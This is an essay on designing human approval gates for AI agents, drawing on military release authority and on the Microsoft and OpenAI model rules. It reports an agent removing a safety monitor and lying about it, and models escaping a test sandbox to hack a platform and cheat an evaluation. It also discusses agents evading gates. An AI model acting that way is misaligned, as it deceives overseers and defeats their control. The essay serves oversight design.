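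That kind of better judgement comes from records and subject knowledge, and rank adds little. A finance director, for example, is a poor judge of whether a database deletion is safe. It is harder to ensure that approvers show restraint. The boat strikes showed that a senior person who wants the result will approve it, and a manager whose bonus depends on the agents' output may be in a similar position.

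### Recognising a grave act in time

Armed forces know fairly well which acts need release authority, since most of them involve a weapon, but an agent may do harm in ways its designers never considered. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance. Thorough testing of long tasks also costs far more than testing a system that gives a single answer, and most organisations that deploy agents can't afford it. If nobody can list the dangerous sequences, it is hard to see how to sort them into tiers.

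This is a good objection to any scheme that tries to predict failures, but tiers can be based on an agent's powers instead. An agent cannot move money without access to a payment system, whatever its reasoning. The coded locks on nuclear weapons work the same way, preventing arming regardless of why someone is trying. If an agent has a dozen narrow tools, engineers can work out roughly the worst that each tool could do. But premise 3 is mostly false for an agent with a general command line and an open internet connection, because one tool reaches almost everything.

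An engineer can often run an agent's proposed command on a copy of the database and look at the result, whereas a pilot cannot do a trial run of a bombing to find out who is in the building. Many of an agent's actions can also be undone, unlike a bombing, so putting one in the wrong tier matters less.

Rehearsing on a copy of a mail server won't show how a customer will react to a letter, and a simulated market may not respond to a large order as the real one would. So premise 3 holds best for software and records, and least well where an action directly affects people or physical equipment.

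### More requests than people

Agents can produce far more requests than any strike cell receives, and the number of reviewers they need is easy to calculate:

Reviewers = (agents × actions per agent per day × share of grave actions × hours per review) ÷ hours each reviewer works

Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents that each take 300 actions a day. One action in 1,000 is grave, a proper review takes ten minutes, and a reviewer can do six hours of this work a day. The company needs 17 reviewers, or 167 if one action in 100 is grave. These figures are invented, but the problem is general, because a company can add a thousand agents in an afternoon but cannot add reviewers nearly as fast.

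In most civilian work, though, the request can wait. A Patriot crew has to decide before the missile arrives, whereas a company chooses how fast its agents work, and a queue usually costs it money without endangering lives. There are exceptions, such as defending a network during a cyber attack. Elsewhere, a shortage of approvers limits how many agents an organisation can run safely, but it doesn't make approval impossible. The difficulty is that a company holding its agents back may lose business to one that doesn't, and managers under that pressure are likely to find reasons to shorten reviews.

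Human approvers may lack competence more than they lack time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task while keeping track of the agent's plan and past actions. The approver is often the user, who mainly wants the work finished. Even experts rely too much on AI when they step slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

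Senior officers usually learn their judgement through years in junior posts. If agents take over a profession's junior work, the people who would have become its approvers may never develop that judgement. Nobody has yet shown this happening on a large scale.

Poor approvals could also affect the agents, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible loop in which training reinforces the results of degraded oversight. If a developer treated every approval as evidence that the action was good, a reviewer who approved an action without reading it would help train later versions to repeat it.

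Premise 4 is therefore true where grave actions are rare and plenty of people already know the work, as in a power company's control room, but not for an organisation that deploys thousands of agents before finding people to supervise them.

### Refusal by soldiers and by models

Soldiers have to obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones, and they can be punished for getting either wrong. Everyone between the commander and the weapon is therefore a possible check on the approver. Some pilots asked to drop bombs for Talon Anvil refused. The check is unreliable, since people under orders have often gone along with terrible acts, and even asking a question can get a soldier discharged, as happened to Harold Hering. But a soldier's conscience is at least partly independent of the person giving the order.

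A model's refusals depend on its training, so whoever can retrain it can remove them. The threat of prison does not deter it either. Its refusals are therefore poor protection against the organisation that controls it. A government that wants to do something unlawful currently has to find people willing to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or talk to a reporter. If agents did the work, the government might only need a model trained to comply. This is a strong reason to keep people at several points in a military chain of command, not only at the top.

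A model with well-trained refusals could still be a useful extra check on an honest approver's mistakes. It doesn't fear for its career, and it might refuse more consistently than frightened or exhausted people. But designers should distinguish refusing to act from refusing to stop. An agent that openly declines to delete a database, even after a person has approved it, usually causes a delay, while one that resists a halt removes the remaining means of correcting it.

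Premise 5 is about whether the agent waits for approval, and recent conduct gives little reason to trust it to do so unaided. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) describes a worse case from July, in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. These cases show that capable models sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the task. They don't show how often an ordinary office agent would try to get past a gate, and an evaluation of hacking skill is an unusual setting.

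The best reply is that software can enforce a gate more strictly than an order can. A gunner told to hold fire can still pull the trigger, but an agent cannot make a payment that the payment system rejects. Cuneo and colleagues recommend enforcing serious prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation where feasible.

But the closed environment in July was also a software barrier, and the models got through it. A gate is only as secure as the system around it, and an agent that is good at finding security flaws is the most likely to find a way past it. Premise 5 can be made true for a narrow agent that never holds the credentials for a grave act, but nobody should assume it is true for a highly capable agent on a complicated network.

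### Copies that share an error

Soldiers differ in upbringing, experience and mood, but copies of one model have the same training, so a situation that misleads one copy may mislead many of them. Suppose 1,000 agents each meet the same kind of request every day, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of handling it wrongly. If the errors are independent, there is about one a day, and more than five in a day roughly once every 1,700 days. If the copies always err together, the average is the same, but the agents make no errors on 999 days out of 1,000 and look safe until the day all 1,000 get it wrong.

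Real cases fall between these extremes. Copies receive different instructions and have different histories, and Anthropic found that fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised a real target more often than the copy attacking it. People also share errors, as the strike cell in Kabul did. The difference between copies and people is one of degree, but it is large enough to undermine tiers assigned one action at a time. A wrongly cancelled prescription might belong in a middle tier, but the same mistake in 1,000 pharmacies within an hour is a public emergency.

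It also weakens review by machine, since adding more copies of the agent's own model as reviewers would hardly help.

Shared errors are easier to find afterwards, though. An auditor who examines 50 of the day's 1,000 actions has only a 5% chance of finding an error that occurs in just one of them, but would certainly find an error that every copy had made. The developer can then correct all the copies at once, which an army cannot do with its officers.

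### Three designs and where each fits

Even if all five premises held, an organisation would still have to compare tiers with the alternatives. It could instead require a person to approve each grave action. It could give the agent a bounded mandate, which is authority granted in advance, with limits and later audits. Or it could keep agents out of the gravest actions.

Approving each action individually is best at catching cases that don't fit the rules. The approver sees the current facts, including ones the policy's writers didn't anticipate, and a named person answers for the result. This approach suits actions that are rare, hard to undo and slow enough to discuss, such as a very large payment, a planned power cut or the deletion of the only copy of a record. A military strike on a fixed building would also fit.

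Under a bounded mandate, people make the main decision once, without a deadline, and with lawyers and engineers present. Cuneo and colleagues propose an "operating envelope" that lists what an agent may do and when it must refer a decision to a person. Records of each consequential action identify the agent, whom it was acting for, the request, and the policy version that permitted the action, and they distinguish what the agent attempted from what took effect. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional retail bank and acknowledge that it still needs testing. A bounded mandate suits frequent, reversible work such as small refunds, scheduling, or writing code that stays separate until someone merges it.

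A ban doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. Inspectors can check whether an agent has the credentials for an act far more easily than whether its approvers are paying attention, and a ban has no exceptions for people to stretch. A ban suits acts for which any realistic rate of mistaken approval is too high, such as launching nuclear weapons, making dangerous pathogens, or changing the agent's own permissions and monitors. Its weakness is that an agent barred from launching a missile can still influence the decision through advice, for example by writing the summary that persuades a president to launch.

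A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the stakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, a review costs $20, and reviewers stop 60% of bad actions, the share of overreach that people blocked in Yan's experiment when asked every time. The other figures are invented. The average review prevents 0.06% of the cost of one bad action, so it pays for itself only if a bad action costs more than about $33,000. If an audit would catch and undo 90% of the damage anyway, the break-even point rises to about $330,000. If a bad action could cost $10 billion, each reviewed action would still carry an expected loss of $4 million. Few tasks are worth that much, so a ban makes more sense.

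| Design | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each grave action | Large payments, planned power cuts, unrecoverable deletions, strikes on fixed sites | Tired or misinformed approvers |
| Bounded mandate with audit | Refunds, scheduling, code kept separate until merged | Harm occurs before the audit |
| Ban | Nuclear launch, dangerous pathogens, an agent's own permissions and monitors | Lost benefits, and influence through advice |

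Missile defence fits none of the tiers well. Firing is grave and irreversible, but there may be no time for approval, and a ban could leave a ship's crew to die. A narrow mandate is probably the least bad choice. A simple automatic mode with fixed criteria may be safer than an agent because engineers can test it more completely.

Most organisations will need all three designs. A hospital might let an agent rearrange appointments under a mandate, require a doctor's approval for each change to a prescription, and give the agent no access to ventilator controls.

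### What Microsoft and OpenAI ask of their models

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bans certain actions, and Microsoft has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

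This ranking addresses the motive behind the July break-in, in which the models broke the rules to do well on a test. It will be hard to teach if training mostly rewards finished tasks, because a model that stops at a closed gate would score worse than one that gets past it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

On 29 October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its GPT models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that under a new section on oversight, GPT should make errors and risks visible and should not bypass monitoring,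 correction or shutdown.

Several of the changes affect approval gates. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a new rule that GPT should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. Without such a rule, an agent could hand a forbidden step to another agent that has no gate. Under the Spec, GPT also should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An agent that is good at predicting what people want will often predict that they would approve, but this wording means the prediction does not count as consent.

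Another rule requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. The rule addresses the mistake Mythos 5 made when it uploaded a malicious package. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects may be real too. The objection is sound, because in an attack the harm to the target is the direct effect.

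OpenAI also moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the highest level of authority in the Spec to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice because of what users could already do. An organisation that relies on the principle should probably prevent its users from overriding it.

Both documents rely mainly on the model's conduct. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It enforces limits externally through separate measures, such as the halt system that cuts off a model's output.

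Good conduct and outside enforcement deal with different failures. The revised Spec makes this harder to see by merging misaligned goals and execution errors, which used to be separate risks, into a single category of failures originating with GPT. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, which is clearly right for anyone building a gate. An agent that makes an execution error brings a faulty request to the gate, where a person may catch it. An agent with a misaligned goal may look for a way around the gate, and a better-informed approver will not help if they never see the request.

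### What the weak premises require of a design

Since the military record doesn't show how much seniority helps, organisations should measure it. An army couldn't randomly assign air strikes to captains and generals, but a company can randomly send harmless planted requests to junior and senior approvers and count how many bad ones each group approves. If juniors approve 4% of the bad requests and seniors 2%, about 1,140 bad requests at each level, spread over many people and weeks, would probably be enough to detect the difference. If seniors do no better, the company can give the work to juniors, whose time costs less.

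To judge better, approvers need facts that do not come from the agent. The gate should take the balance, the recipient or the patient's record directly from the system that holds it, and show the agent's explanation separately. The approver for a higher tier should know the subject and should not earn more for approving.

If people cannot tell which of an agent's acts are grave, they should narrow its tools until they can. The agent should start with a short list of permitted powers and be blocked from everything else. Where rehearsal is possible, the software should first run the exact command on a copy. Asking the agent to repeat the whole task in a test environment is less useful, because it may act differently the next time.

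Because reviewers are scarce, their number has to limit the number of agents. When the review queue is full, the agents should wait, and nobody should shorten reviews to clear it. Developers should also keep unchecked approvals out of training data so that a brief lapse in reviewing does not shape later models.

An agent may not stop by itself, so the credentials for grave acts have to stay in a system that it cannot read or change. Before anyone relies on that system, security testers should try to break into it with the help of models at least as capable as the agent. They should also test ordinary faults. For example, if a connection fails after an approved payment and the software tries again, it must not pay the supplier twice on one approval.

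Because copies of an agent can share the same errors, limits should apply to all the copies together. If 50 agents try to cancel the same kind of prescription within an hour, the system should hold the remaining cancellations until a pharmacist has reviewed them, even though each would have been allowed on its own. The model that screens the agents' requests should come from a different developer where possible, although models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.
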